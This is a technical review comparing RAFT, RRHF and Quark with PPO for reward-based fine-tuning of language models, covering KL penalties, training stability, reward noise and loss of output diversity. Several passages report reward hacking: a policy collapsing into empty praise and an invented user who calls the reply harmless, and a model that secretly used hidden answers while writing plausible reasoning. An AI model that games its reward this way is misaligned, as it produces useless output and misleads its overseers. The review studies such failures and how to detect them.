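Quark's result is so lopsided because the edge of the top band happens to fall between the two wordings. RAFT's preference for C2 is mild at first but grows with every round. Reinforcement learning with a moderate $\beta$ keeps nearly all the variety when it reaches its target. If rewards only mark answers as right or wrong, all correct answers tie, so one round of filtering keeps their relative proportions.

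### The direction of the KL term

KL divergence isn't symmetric, and PPO and Quark use it in opposite directions. PPO's penalty is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which most papers call the reverse KL. It averages over responses sampled from the policy. Quark's penalty is the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \| \pi_\theta)$, which averages over responses sampled from the reference model.

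The reverse KL heavily penalises responses that the reference model would hardly ever give. Suppose that the policy puts 10% of its probability on a response that the reference model gives once in a million samples, and otherwise matches the reference model. The reverse KL is then 1.06, while the forward KL is only 0.11. Dong and colleagues chose the reverse KL for RAFT's optional term because it discourages such responses.

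The forward KL is harsh on forgetting. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derive what reinforcement learning would aim at if its penalty were the forward KL:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)}$$

The constant $\lambda$ is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities add up to one. With $\beta = 1$, A to D would have probabilities of 0.126, 0.138, 0.170 and 0.566. The difference between the reverse and forward KL is clearer if A is terrible, with a reward of −10. Its probability falls to about four in a million under the reverse KL, but is still 3% under the forward KL, which would be far too high for a harmful response.

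Even the forward KL cannot preserve variety when $\beta$ is small. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* proves that all responses other than the best have a combined probability of at most $\beta(1 - \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{best}))/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best reward and the next. With $\beta = 0.05$ in the original example, A, B and C would have a combined probability of at most 4.5%.

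*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how adding a forward KL penalty affects likelihood training. The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 10,000 medical questions with known answers. Adding the penalty to ordinary SFT lowered average test accuracy from 33.4% to 31.0%. A variant of SFT that gives more weight to answers the policy already assigns high probability made the policy drift far from the original model, and adding the penalty to this variant raised accuracy from 29.2% to 42.0%. The penalty seems to help most when the training loss tends to cause a lot of drift.

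### When the policy cannot match its target

RAFT and PPO also differ in the direction of the KL divergence they minimise between the policy and its target. Likelihood training on samples from a target minimises the forward KL from the target to the policy, as Zeng and colleagues note for SFT, so RAFT minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{(n)} \| \pi_\theta)$. Maximising PPO's objective minimises the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi^*)$, by Dymetman's identity. For a given target, both directions have the same optimum if the policy can match the target exactly. If it can't, minimising the forward KL spreads the policy over everything the target might produce, including some bad responses in between, while minimising the reverse KL tends to concentrate it on a few reliably good responses.

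Dymetman shows this with a tiny model that generates three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and receives a reward if the last digit equals the first. The model chooses each digit based only on the previous one, so it cannot use the first digit when choosing the last. The reference model gets 35% of sequences right. Training with a KL penalty and $\beta = 0.1$ makes the model almost always right, but 97% of its output is the single sequence 000. Fitting the same model to the reference model's correct sequences by minimising forward KL keeps its output varied, but only 39% of its sequences are right.

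Both failures are extreme because the model is so limited. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) describes the same trade-off for language models, where the forward KL keeps more diversity but loses some precision. A single round of RAFT should therefore err towards too much variety. Repeated selection over many rounds reduces that variety, which is consistent with the fall in randomness that Xiong and colleagues measured during RAFT training.

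Estimating the forward KL directly requires samples from the target, and $\pi^*$ is hard to sample from. The reverse KL, which PPO uses instead, needs only samples from the policy. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) gives this as the reason reinforcement learning uses the reverse KL. RAFT avoids the problem by using a target that is easy to sample from.

### Fitting the best-of-n distribution directly

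Several later methods explicitly target the best-of-$n$ distribution and try to fit it better than RAFT does. BOND (Google DeepMind, 2024) minimises a weighted sum of the forward and reverse KL. The forward part is RAFT's loss, and the reverse part is a policy-gradient loss with the response's estimated rank as the reward. In a summarisation experiment with $n = 8$, Sessa and colleagues found that minimising the forward KL alone raised the rank of the policy's responses clearly less than minimising the reverse KL alone. An equal mix raised the rank about as much as the reverse KL did, while also keeping the forward KL low. According to Sessa and colleagues, variational best-of-$n$ (2024) uses only the reverse KL, and BoNBoN (2024) combines SFT on the best response with a DPO-style loss on the best and worst.

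The practical version, J-BOND, draws only three responses per prompt, two from an *anchor* (a slowly updated average of the policy's past weights) and one from the policy. It trains on the better of the anchor's two responses and penalises the policy's response by $\log 16$ if it scores below both. A median response scores below both a quarter of the time, so its expected reward is $-\log 2$, which matches the ideal reward $\log F = \log 0.5$. Because the anchor keeps moving, the process resembles RAFT with $n = 2$ and very many small rounds.

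On the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, J-BOND reached a higher reward at a given KL divergence than REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, did with any of four penalty strengths. Google used J-BOND to train the released Gemma 1.1 models.

### Is this reinforcement learning?

Lu and colleagues call Quark "an online, off-policy reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm", although people often present these methods as alternatives to RL. Quark is online because it keeps sampling from the policy, and off-policy because it also trains on samples from earlier versions. In the RAFT paper, Dong and colleagues start from the same goal as RL, maximising expected reward. A robotics textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), calls the whole family "reinforcement learning via supervised learning", which covers filtering examples by reward, weighting them by reward, and giving the model the reward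 as an input. RAFT filters examples, and Quark gives the model the reward as an input.

There is also a mathematical link. For rewards that are never negative, and samples from the reference model,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\, r\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[r\left(1 + \log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)\right]$$

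The inequality holds because $u \ge 1 + \log u$ for any positive $u$. Training can change only one term on the right-hand side, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r \log \pi_\theta]$, which is the SFT objective with each response weighted by its reward. Maximising this term is called *reward-weighted regression*, and it raises a lower bound on the expected reward. If the reward is 1 for the winner among $n$ samples and 0 for the others, the weighted objective is RAFT's.

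In the example, weighting by the original rewards gives A to D probabilities of 0, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, with an average reward of 2.0. The bound guarantees only 1.61 for this policy. For the policy that always answers D, which has the highest possible reward, the bound is minus infinity. One round of weighted SFT therefore never produces a policy that always gives the best response. The weights also depend on the reward's zero point. Adding 1 to every reward changes the probabilities to 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, while the targets of PPO and RAFT stay the same.

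*Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) notes that the bound is exact only when the policy equals the model that produced the samples. Zhu and colleagues show the same for SFT on successful responses and add that the bound loosens as the policy drifts. This gives a theoretical reason for RAFT's repeated sampling, because each round starts from a policy that matches its samples. At the start of a round, RAFT's average gradient also equals that of a policy-gradient method that gives winners a reward of 1 and losers 0. The two gradients then diverge because RAFT keeps training on the same samples without correcting for changes in the policy.

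So "not reinforcement learning" fairly describes how RAFT and Quark update the policy, but not the problem they solve. The description fits RRHF better, because RRHF usually samples only once, often from other models, and its ranking loss penalises a misordered pair just as much even when the policy would almost never write either response. No bound of this kind connects that loss to the expected reward.

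## Why are these methods steadier than PPO, and what can still go wrong?

PPO has several parts that affect one another during training, so an error in one can spread to the rest. The value model learns to predict rewards while the policy keeps changing. The probability ratios can grow too large, and the size of the updates depends on the reward's scale. Each update also changes the samples that PPO learns from next. RAFT, RRHF and Quark deal with these problems as follows:

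| Problem in PPO | RAFT | RRHF | Quark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned value model | Compares responses to the same prompt | Compares responses to the same prompt | Compares responses across the pool |
| Probability ratios | Not in the loss | Not in the loss | Not in the loss |
| Reward scale | Uses only the order of rewards | Uses only the order | Uses only the order |
| Sampling during training | Once per round | All before training | Once per round |

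### The value model

Early in training, the value model's predictions can be far off. Suppose four responses to a prompt score 1.6, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.4, but the value model predicts 1.0. With $\lambda = 1$ and no KL penalty, the first token of every response has a positive advantage, so PPO pushes up that token's probability even in the worst response. This error cancels out over many samples, because pushing everything up equally changes nothing, but it adds noise in a small batch. With $\lambda$ below 1, the value model's errors also bias the updates.

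RAFT would train on the response that scored 2.4, and RRHF would train the model to rank all four in order. Neither relies on a prediction that could be wrong. Quark uses reward bands instead of the prediction.

### Probability ratios

Before clipping, PPO's objective for a token is the probability ratio $\rho_t$ times the advantage. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t\big) = \rho_t\, \hat{A}_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

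If a token with a positive advantage has become three times as likely since sampling, PPO's unclipped objective gives $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ three times as much weight as it did at first. The objective therefore pushes the probability up harder as it rises, and PPO needs clipping to stop this. Likelihood training always gives $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ a weight of 1, so it doesn't need clipping.

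However, PPO's probability ratio corrects for the fact that an older version of the policy wrote the sample. RAFT and RRHF simply imitate their best samples, including ones that the current policy would no longer produce. Quark trains on samples from every earlier round, but this is less of a problem because a low-reward label is equally accurate whichever version of the policy wrote the text.

### Reward scale

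Ranking protects against an overconfident reward model as well as an arbitrary scale or zero point. Dong and colleagues compared their reward model's predicted preferences with the human labels and found it overconfident about strong preferences. PPO trains on the inflated reward gaps that ranking discards.

The protection disappears if the ranking includes a KL term. In the earlier example of RAFT's optional penalty, $\beta = 0.1$ reversed the order of two replies. If the reward model's scores were ten times as large, the adjusted scores would be 19.6 and 17.9, and the original winner would stay ahead. Anyone who uses this term therefore has to match $\beta$ to the reward's scale, as in PPO. Quark avoids this by putting its KL penalty in the loss, where the size of the reward doesn't appear.

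### Sampling during training

PPO generates a new batch after every few gradient steps, so a bad update leads to worse samples, which may lead to another bad update. Quark samples less often, and its toxicity run took 500 gradient steps between rounds of sampling. RRHF normally does all its sampling before training, which makes it about as predictable as SFT. Yuan and colleagues added only 30 lines to existing SFT code and trained with the same settings. Their three runs from Alpaca ended with rewards of −1.01, −1.02 and −1.05. The loss fell as the reward rose, so researchers can monitor training without repeatedly generating and scoring responses.

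The table shows how long training took for 7-billion-parameter policies. The RAFT and PPO times are from Dong and colleagues, who ran each method until the reward had levelled off for three rounds. The RRHF times are from Yuan and colleagues, who used faster GPUs, so these times aren't comparable with the others.

| Method | Hardware | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| RAFT, $n = 8$ | 8 A40 GPUs | 5.0 |
| RAFT, $n = 16$ | 8 A40 GPUs | 6.05 |
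| RAFT, $n = 32$ | 8 A40 GPUs | 7.05 |
| PPO, fastest setting | 8 A40 GPUs | 8.7 |
| RRHF, sampling and training | 8 A100 GPUs | 8–12 |
| RRHF with online sampling | 8 A100 GPUs | about 30 |

RAFT with $n = 32$ generated about 2.7 times as many responses in total as with $n = 8$, but took only 41% longer, partly because it needed fewer rounds. RAFT trained all the policy's weights, while PPO used LoRA.

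RAFT takes 7 hours to train and PPO takes 8.7, a modest gap. Tuning widens it, since running all six combinations of KL weight and learning rate in the PPO search would take at least 52 hours. RAFT has fewer settings to tune, but it has no standard version to copy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls rejection sampling, the approach RAFT uses, one of the most widely used and least documented methods in the field.

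Dong and colleagues expect faster text-generation software to speed up RAFT further. PPO would probably benefit too, because it can generate text with the same software and recompute the probabilities with gradients afterwards. Dong and colleagues suggest that it may not, because PPO needs gradients through the responses.

### Did PPO need its safeguards?

Ahmadian and colleagues agree that PPO needs a lot of compute and is hard to tune, but they don't see this as a reason to avoid reinforcement learning. They argue that PPO's safeguards were designed for policies that start from scratch, such as those for simulated robots, and that a fine-tuned language model doesn't need them. After the first token of a response, their SFT version of Llama gave about 60% of the probability to its most likely token at each step, and over 90% to the top 16 tokens in a vocabulary of 32,000. With so few plausible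 choices, the gradients should vary less from sample to sample.

They tested this by removing parts of PPO while training Llama-7B on the HH dataset. First they varied $\lambda$ and found that the reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$, where the value model serves only as a baseline subtracted from the actual reward. The reward fell steadily as they lowered $\lambda$ to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. In this setting, the bias added by lowering $\lambda$ outweighed the reduction in noise.

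On average, PPO's clipping affected less than 5% of the loss in a batch, and turning it off either made no difference or slightly improved the reward. Removing the probability ratio as well did no harm, and left a plain policy gradient, one of the oldest methods in reinforcement learning.

RLOO goes further and removes the value model too. For $n$ responses to a prompt, its gradient is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[R(x, y_i) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R(x, y_j)\Big]\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

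where $R$ is the reward minus the KL penalty. Each response's baseline is the average of the others. In the RAFT example, the four replies about cooking had rewards of 0.6, −0.3, 2.0 and 1.1. Ignoring the penalty, RLOO gives them weights of −0.33, −1.53, 1.53 and 0.33, while RAFT gives the third a weight of 1 and the others 0. RLOO therefore also learns from the three replies that RAFT discards, and it had higher win rates than RAFT in Ahmadian and colleagues' comparisons.

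The ablations by Ahmadian and colleagues cover a mild case, because the policy couldn't drift far from its samples in only two gradient steps per batch. Xiong and colleagues got a different result on mathematics problems. When they added the probability ratio to RAFT, the model did worse than with plain RAFT if the ratio was unclipped, but better if it was clipped. They suggest that clipping matters because the ratios it limits, though rare, are extreme.

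Their setting seems more prone to trouble. RAFT trains only on successes, so any ratio in its objective feeds the upward loop described above, with no failures to push probabilities down. The responses could also run to 4,096 tokens, which leaves more room for an extreme ratio. The two studies agree that training without any ratio is stable. RAFT, RRHF and Quark all train this way, but so do plain policy gradients, so much of their stability advantage is over PPO in particular, not reinforcement learning in general.

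### What happened when RRHF sampled online

Yuan and colleagues also tried RRHF with online sampling on the HH dataset, updating the model that generated the samples every 32 gradient steps. They kept the same loss, reward model and starting model (Alpaca). The average reward soon reached 0.34, by far the highest of any of their models, compared with −1.02 for ordinary RRHF and −1.24 for the human-preferred replies.

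The replies were useless because they had no content. The model thanked the user, said it was glad to have helped and offered more help. The replies' perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable they are to a mid-sized GPT-2 model, was 63.78, compared with 14.75 for ordinary RRHF. Models trained this way also tended to add an imaginary user who called the reply harmless and helpful. Cutting off these extra turns before scoring didn't remove the empty politeness.

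Subtracting a KL penalty from the reward, with $\beta = 0.01$, largely solved the problem. Perplexity fell to 19.76 and the reward to −0.86, which was still higher than the −0.94 reached by three rounds of ordinary RRHF. But the penalty required a reference model and a weight to tune, and online sampling remained slow. Yuan and colleagues noted that this went against their original aim.

Online RRHF has no value model or probability ratios, so neither can explain the collapse. PPO also sampled online from Alpaca, but with a KL penalty, and its perplexity was only 13.84. Online RRHF probably collapsed because it trained on fresh samples scored by a flawed reward model, with nothing to limit how far the policy drifted.

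### Why a fixed set of samples is safer

The starting model might give a certain kind of empty reply once in 10,000 samples, and the reward model might wrongly prefer it to everything else. With four samples per prompt, that reply would appear among the candidates for about 0.04% of prompts, so it would remain rare if RRHF or RAFT trained on those samples only once.

With repeated sampling, its share grows in every round. Since $m$ exact rounds of best-of-$n$ amount to one round of best-of-$n^m$, the reply's probability after $m$ rounds is

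$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{4^m}$$

This rises from 0.16% after two rounds to 10% after five and 81% after seven. Real rounds are less effective than exact ones, but online RRHF updates its sampling model far more often. Its usual three epochs take up to 3,600 steps, enough for more than a hundred updates at one every 32 steps.

By the same calculation, a fixed set of samples will also rarely include an excellent reply that the starting model gives once in 10,000 samples. This is why the rewards of the models that Yuan and colleagues trained stayed close to the average reward of the best candidates. One way around this limit is to add good responses from people or stronger models, as they did for Wombat. This improves the candidates without letting the policy search for flaws in the reward model.

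Perplexity can rise sharply even when the candidate set is fixed. When RRHF started from LLaMA, which had not been instruction-tuned, and used candidates from diverse beam search and the dataset, training raised perplexity from 20.78 to 67.12. That is higher than in the online collapse, although the reward was only −1.34. With candidates from ordinary beam search, perplexity was 17.03.

### Over-optimisation in RAFT

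RAFT samples again in every round, so it has no such cap. To test it for over-optimisation, Dong and colleagues trained against two deliberately weak reward models, one based on the smallest GPT-2 and the other on the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. They tracked the score from their usual 3-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for real quality.

With both RAFT and PPO, the stand-in score rose and then fell, while the weak model's score kept rising or levelled off. Against the GPT-2 reward model, RAFT reached a much higher peak than PPO on both scores but then lost much of its gain on the stand-in. Against GPT-Neo, RAFT's peak was only slightly higher than PPO's, and the later decline was much smaller because GPT-Neo agreed more closely with the stand-in.

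The decline typically began when the weak model's score slowed or levelled off, so Dong and colleagues recommend stopping early. That advice fits poorly with their main recipe, which runs RAFT until the reward stops rising. The experiment may also understate the problem, because the stand-in was itself an imperfect reward model trained on the HH comparisons and couldn't reveal errors it shared with the weaker models.

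A better reward model can help more than extra samples. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes adversarial training that makes a reward model more cautious about responses that exploit its mistakes. The table gives win rates against human-written responses on film reviews, with rejection sampling at four values of $n$:

| Reward model | $n = 16$ | $n = 32$ | $n = 64$ | $n = 128$ |
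|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.4% | 32.0% | 32.0% | 34.2% |
| Pessimistic | 38.2% | 36.6% | 39.2% | 36.8% |

Sixteen samples with the pessimistic model gave a higher win rate than 128 with the ordinary one.

Quark also depends on its reward. Lu and colleagues warn that their models inherit the social biases of the Perspective API. They also had people rate the text to confirm that it was less toxic.

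### Does noise in the reward hurt RAFT?

Two experiments seem to disagree about this. Dong and colleagues claim that RAFT tolerates noisy rewards, whereas Ahmadian and colleagues call it fragile.

Dong and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the reward and compared RAFT, using 32 samples per prompt, with PPO. They also tried occasional biases that shifted the scores of all the responses to a prompt, or of single responses. PPO learned much more slowly under noise and reached a lower true reward, while RAFT was largely unaffected. One reason is that PPO's value model also has to learn from the noisy scores. PPO was also at a disadvantage because Dong and colleagues skipped their usual step of recentring its reward near zero.

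Ahmadian and colleagues compared RAFT with RLOO after adding noise with standard deviations of 1, 3 and 5. Both methods ended with lower rewards, but RAFT's fell far more at 3 and 5.

A rough calculation shows how much the amount of noise matters. If the true rewards for a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, then picking the best of $n$ noisy scores keeps this fraction of the usual gain:

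$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + \sigma^2}}$$

Before RAFT training, Dong and colleagues' SFT model had average best-of-8 and best-of-32 rewards of 2.48 and 3.43 at temperature 1.0, which suggests that $s$ is about 1.5. Noise of 1 then leaves 83% of the gain, so 32 noisy samples are about as useful as 15 clean ones. Noise of 3 leaves 45%, and noise of 5 leaves 29%. Ahmadian and colleagues used a different reward model, but its scale was similar, since their trained models' rewards on HH had a standard deviation of about 1.8.

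RLOO handles heavy noise better than RAFT because it uses every score. Random errors that average to zero make its individual updates less accurate but don't change the average update. RAFT gives a response selected by mistake the same weight as one selected correctly, and its average update shrinks as noise makes the selection more random. But a single score that is far too high can cause a huge update in RLOO, while in RAFT it can at most cause one bad response to be selected. Shifting all the scores for a prompt by the same amount affects neither method.

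The two results don't conflict, because RAFT can be more robust than PPO to moderate noise and less robust than RLOO to heavy noise. But the experiments used different amounts of noise and different numbers of samples, and neither compared all three methods.

### Strong KL penalties

The two groups' results on KL penalties can be reconciled in a similar way. Ahmadian and colleagues trained the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on the HH dataset with two samples per prompt. With $\beta = 0.1$, RAFT and RLOO ended equally far from the reference model, but RLOO had the higher reward. With $\beta$ at 0.25, 0.5 and 1, RAFT had a lower reward than RLOO and also drifted further from the reference model.

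A penalty on drift can leave RAFT further from the starting model because it only affects which sample RAFT chooses. RAFT then trains on that sample at full strength, even if both samples have drifted. A strong penalty can also outweigh the reward, so that RAFT chooses the worse reply. RLOO, by contrast, can lower the probability of whichever sample has the worse combination of reward and drift. The penalties that did restrain RAFT in Dong and colleagues' experiments were at most 0.1, with eight samples to choose from.

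### Loss of variety

A policy can lose variety in its outputs even when the reward is accurate. After Xiong and colleagues saw randomness fall rapidly under RAFT, they let probabilities in their modified version rise by up to 28% before clipping, instead of 20%. This kept the policy's choices more random and improved its results late in training.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tests more directly what causes the narrowing. Training only on tokens with advantages of zero or more reduced randomness more than any other variant, while training only on tokens with advantages of zero or less kept it high. RAFT makes only the first kind of update. RRHF's ranking loss and Quark's lower bands make some use of bad responses, which may be why Quark's text became much less varied when Lu and colleagues trained on the top band alone.

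It may also help to leave out some correct responses. *GRPODropout* (2026) describes removing some that the policy was already likely to give. Across three model sizes and ten benchmarks, this improved on ordinary GRPO and slowed the policy's loss of randomness, although it didn't beat the strongest competing method at every size. Training on an answer the policy would give anyway teaches it little and takes probability from the alternatives. When rewards are only right or wrong, RAFT trains on many such answers, because likely answers make up most of its samples.

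Another remedy is to vary the samples deliberately. Self-training usually draws solutions independently, so most of them follow the model's most likely approach. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) proposes sampling different approaches to a problem instead. It reports an advantage over independent sampling, even when independent sampling had a larger budget or found more correct answers.

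### Warning signs

Perplexity was a clear warning sign in the online RRHF run, where Yuan and colleagues measured it on the policy's own replies. Dong and colleagues measured it on human-preferred replies, which is less likely to reveal strange output. Yuan and colleagues' measure still needs a baseline, since the HH dataset's human-preferred replies scored 21.46 on it and the rejected ones 121.29.

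Reply length can reveal problems that don't show up in the reward. In Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments with Llama on HH, PPO's replies averaged only 16.5 tokens, against 62.4 for RAFT with four samples per prompt. PPO also had the highest score for variety in two-word sequences, 0.60 against RAFT's 0.43, but short replies have less room for repetition, so such a score is hard to interpret without checking length.

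Word counts can also miss a loss of variety in meaning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares 16 responses to each prompt at several stages of training. The estimated number of different answers among them fell from about 3.4 for the base model to 1.8 after training, and to 1.3 on one set of school mathematics problems, but a measure of variety in wording stayed level or rose. Dong and colleagues judged RAFT's variety by wording, so they could have missed a similar loss.

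The selected samples may be the most useful thing to watch. In an early experiment, Dong and colleagues' reward model scored replies with emoji and the # symbol too highly, and the policy soon used both throughout its replies. They noticed because the variety of the selected samples dropped quickly, and they fixed it by cleaning or deleting those samples before training on them. Researchers can inspect PPO's samples too, but RAFT has a natural pause between selection and training when they can remove the bad ones.

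Reading the samples doesn't always reveal reward hacking. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) hid the answers to mathematics problems in what looked like problem ID numbers. The model learned to use these answers while writing plausible reasoning. To identify genuine solutions, the researchers replaced the hidden answer with a wrong one and checked whether the model still solved the problem. A 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning was poor at detecting the cheating early in training, scoring at most 43% on F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms.

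Wang and colleagues did better by examining the gradient that each solution would produce in training. They grouped solutions with similar gradients and had a strong language model label 16 examples from each of two groups. When they used the result to choose samples for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the trained model cheated less and performed better on the real task.

A simpler check measures how predictable the training text is, without needing access to the model. *No Model Required* (2026) applies this check to Llama-3.1-8B as it trains for six rounds on its own documents, keeping 40 of 80 each round. The check detects that the model's output is narrowing, and using it to choose the 40 documents reduces the narrowing. It doesn't measure quality, so in RAFT it could supplement the reward model but not replace it.

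## What did the methods' own authors find when they compared them with PPO?

The papers that introduced Quark (2022), RRHF and RAFT (both 2023) all report results at least as good as PPO's. The experiments used small models of up to 7 billion parameters. In most of them, the researchers trained the PPO baseline themselves, so the results depend on how well they set it up, and they had an interest in outperforming it.

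### Reward scores on dialogue

Yuan and colleagues trained each of three 7-billion-parameter models with both PPO and RRHF, using the same reward model. RRHF's candidate responses came from diverse beam search and the dataset. The table gives average rewards on HH test prompts.

| Starting model | Before | PPO | RRHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | −1.89 | −1.62 | −1.34 |
| Alpaca + SFT | −1.46 | −1.25 | −1.19 |
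| Alpaca | −1.18 | −1.03 | −1.03 |

They write that RRHF did better than PPO "consistently" on this measure, but the two tied on Alpaca, the best of the three starting models. RRHF scored slightly higher there, at −0.96, when it sampled its candidates randomly, as PPO did. Picking the best of four Alpaca responses, with no further training, gave −0.97.

The two methods also used different data. PPO trained only on its own samples, while RRHF also trained on the dataset's replies. Without those replies, RRHF scored −1.08 with Alpaca, slightly below PPO. The replies mattered even more for LLaMA, which gained nothing from its own diverse samples. RRHF's ability to use such replies is an advantage, but the difference in data makes the table a poor test of whether a ranking loss optimises a reward better than PPO does.

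The result was the same for film reviews. Yuan and colleagues compared RRHF with PPO results that another group published in 2022. They used that group's version of GPT-2 and the same sentiment classifier as the reward. The starting model scored 0.539.

| Method | No KL penalty | KL penalty, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.796 | 0.626 |
| RRHF, own completions | 0.799 | – |
| RRHF, own completions and original endings | 0.861 | – |
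| RRHF with online sampling | 0.990 | 0.635 |

RRHF matched PPO when it learned only from its own completions, and it did better than PPO when the reviews' original endings were added. The score of 0.990 came from the online run that gave different reviews the same sentence of praise, so it is evidence that the reward was weak, not that the method was good. With the same KL penalty, online RRHF and PPO performed almost equally.

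RRHF also had a lower perplexity than PPO without the penalty, about 32 against 43. But all four RRHF models scored between 32.077 and 32.088, including the one that kept repeating itself, so the lower perplexity is weak evidence that RRHF's text was more fluent.

Dong and colleagues started both RAFT and PPO from the same supervised fine-tuned LLaMA-7B. They measured perplexity on human-preferred replies and trained both RAFT models at temperature 1.0.

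| Model | Reward | Perplexity | Average reply length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.772 | 3.781 | 145.4 |
| PPO, KL weight 0.1 | 2.077 | 4.156 | 127.8 |
| PPO, KL weight 0.05 | 2.16 | 4.469 | 125.0 |
| RAFT, $n = 8$ | 2.143 | 3.921 | 146.1 |
| RAFT, $n = 32$ | 2.294 | 4.031 | 156.2 |

All four trained models scored higher than the dataset's human-preferred replies, which averaged 1.873. The paper's main comparison is between RAFT with $n = 32$ and PPO with a KL weight of 0.1. Halving that weight raised PPO's reward slightly above RAFT's with $n = 8$ but worsened its perplexity. RAFT's lead in reward is therefore small and depends on drawing many samples, but its lead in perplexity is more consistent. Dong and colleagues also tried a third KL weight, 0.01, but left it out of the results tables.

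When Dong and colleagues plotted reward against perplexity, RAFT balanced the two better than PPO only after the reward passed about 1.85. They acknowledge that PPO may be preferable for someone who wants to change the model only slightly, because RAFT's first rounds of fine-tuning change it a lot.

### Toxicity and sentiment

Lu and colleagues compared Quark with PPO on GPT-2 Large, which continues text and doesn't follow instructions. The rewards came from classifiers for toxicity and sentiment, not from a model of human preferences. Their results show how well Quark can suppress one measurable property of text, which is a narrower task than making a chatbot helpful and harmless.

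The toxicity prompts in the table are 10,000 from the collection used in training and a set of story-writing prompts from a different dataset. For the sentiment tests, the researchers trained one model to write positively and another to write negatively, and gave each model prompts with the opposite sentiment.

| Test | GPT-2 | PPO | Quark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity probability, familiar prompts | 0.520 | 0.044 | 0.035 |
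| Toxicity probability, story prompts | 0.610 | 0.048 | 0.018 |
| Positive text after negative prompts (higher is better) | 0% | 43.1% | 46.6% |
| Positive text after positive prompts (lower is better) | 99.1% | 32.2% | 27.5% |

Quark beat PPO in all four comparisons, and its text had a lower perplexity each time. On familiar prompts the difference in toxicity was small. About 350 of the 10,000 prompts led to at least one toxic continuation with Quark, compared with 440 with PPO and 5,200 with the original GPT-2. Both were also a large improvement on DExperts, the strongest of the older methods tested, which produced a toxic continuation for about 1,280 prompts. The gap between Quark and PPO was wider on story prompts, which suggests that what Quark learned carried over better to unfamiliar text.

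With 10,000 prompts, the random choice of test prompts is unlikely to explain even the smaller gap. Random variation between training runs might explain it, but Lu and colleagues say they lacked the computing resources to repeat the training enough times to measure that variation.

The abstract also lists repetition among the tasks where Quark outperforms methods "like PPO", but the repetition experiment had no PPO baseline. It compared Quark only with methods that change the training loss.

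### What human judges preferred

Human judgements matter here because the researchers used the same reward function to train and score the models, so a method that exploited a flaw in that function would have scored higher for doing so.

The classifier that supplied the reward in the sentiment experiment was trained on film reviews, so PPO may have learned that text resembling a review scores well. Two of the three samples that Lu and colleagues print from the PPO model trained to write positively hint at this. One, continuing a sentence about Americans, breaks off into "My first gripe with this film", and the other turns to an actor's performance. Three samples are too few to establish this.

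The next table gives the human verdicts as percentages. For Quark, the ties are whatever share neither side won.

| Comparison with PPO | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF, better reply | 27 | 48 | 25 |
| RAFT ($n = 32$), better reply than PPO with KL weight 0.1 | 66 | 20 | 14 |
| RAFT ($n = 32$), better reply than PPO with KL weight 0.05 | 44 | 24 | 32 |
| Quark, less toxic, familiar prompts | 12 | 76 | 12 |
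| Quark, less toxic, story prompts | 15 | 77 | 8 |
| Quark, more positive | 16 | 78 | 6 |
| Quark, more negative | 37 | 42 | 21 |

RRHF and PPO were statistically tied. Judges favoured RRHF by 27 to 25, which Yuan and colleagues describe as RRHF outperforming PPO, but a split at least this uneven would occur about 89% of the time if the judges had no real preference. The judges were also inconsistent with each other. On 30 pairs that all of them labelled, two judges gave the same verdict 57.7% of the time and opposite verdicts about 16% of the time. However, they clearly preferred RRHF's replies to the dataset's human-preferred ones, by 59 to 11, so they could recognise a large difference.

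In the Quark paper, Lu and colleagues report that raters found Quark's text less toxic than every baseline's on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. But on familiar prompts Quark and PPO tied, with each judged less toxic in 12% of comparisons. Raters there preferred Quark's text for fluency, by 28% to 18%, and for relevance to the prompt, by 22% to 14%. The evaluation included about 200 comparisons with PPO across both kinds of prompts, each judged by three raters.

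RAFT has the strongest result with human judges of the three methods, but only against one of its two PPO baselines. Seven people shared the 100 pairs of replies in each comparison, without knowing which model had written which reply. They preferred RAFT to PPO with the higher KL weight by 66 to 14, which is far too lopsided to be chance. Against PPO with the lower KL weight, RAFT led by 44 to 32, and a split like that would occur about one time in five if the judges had no preference. People seem to have liked PPO better with the lower KL weight, so that is the fairer baseline, and RAFT's advantage over it is uncertain.

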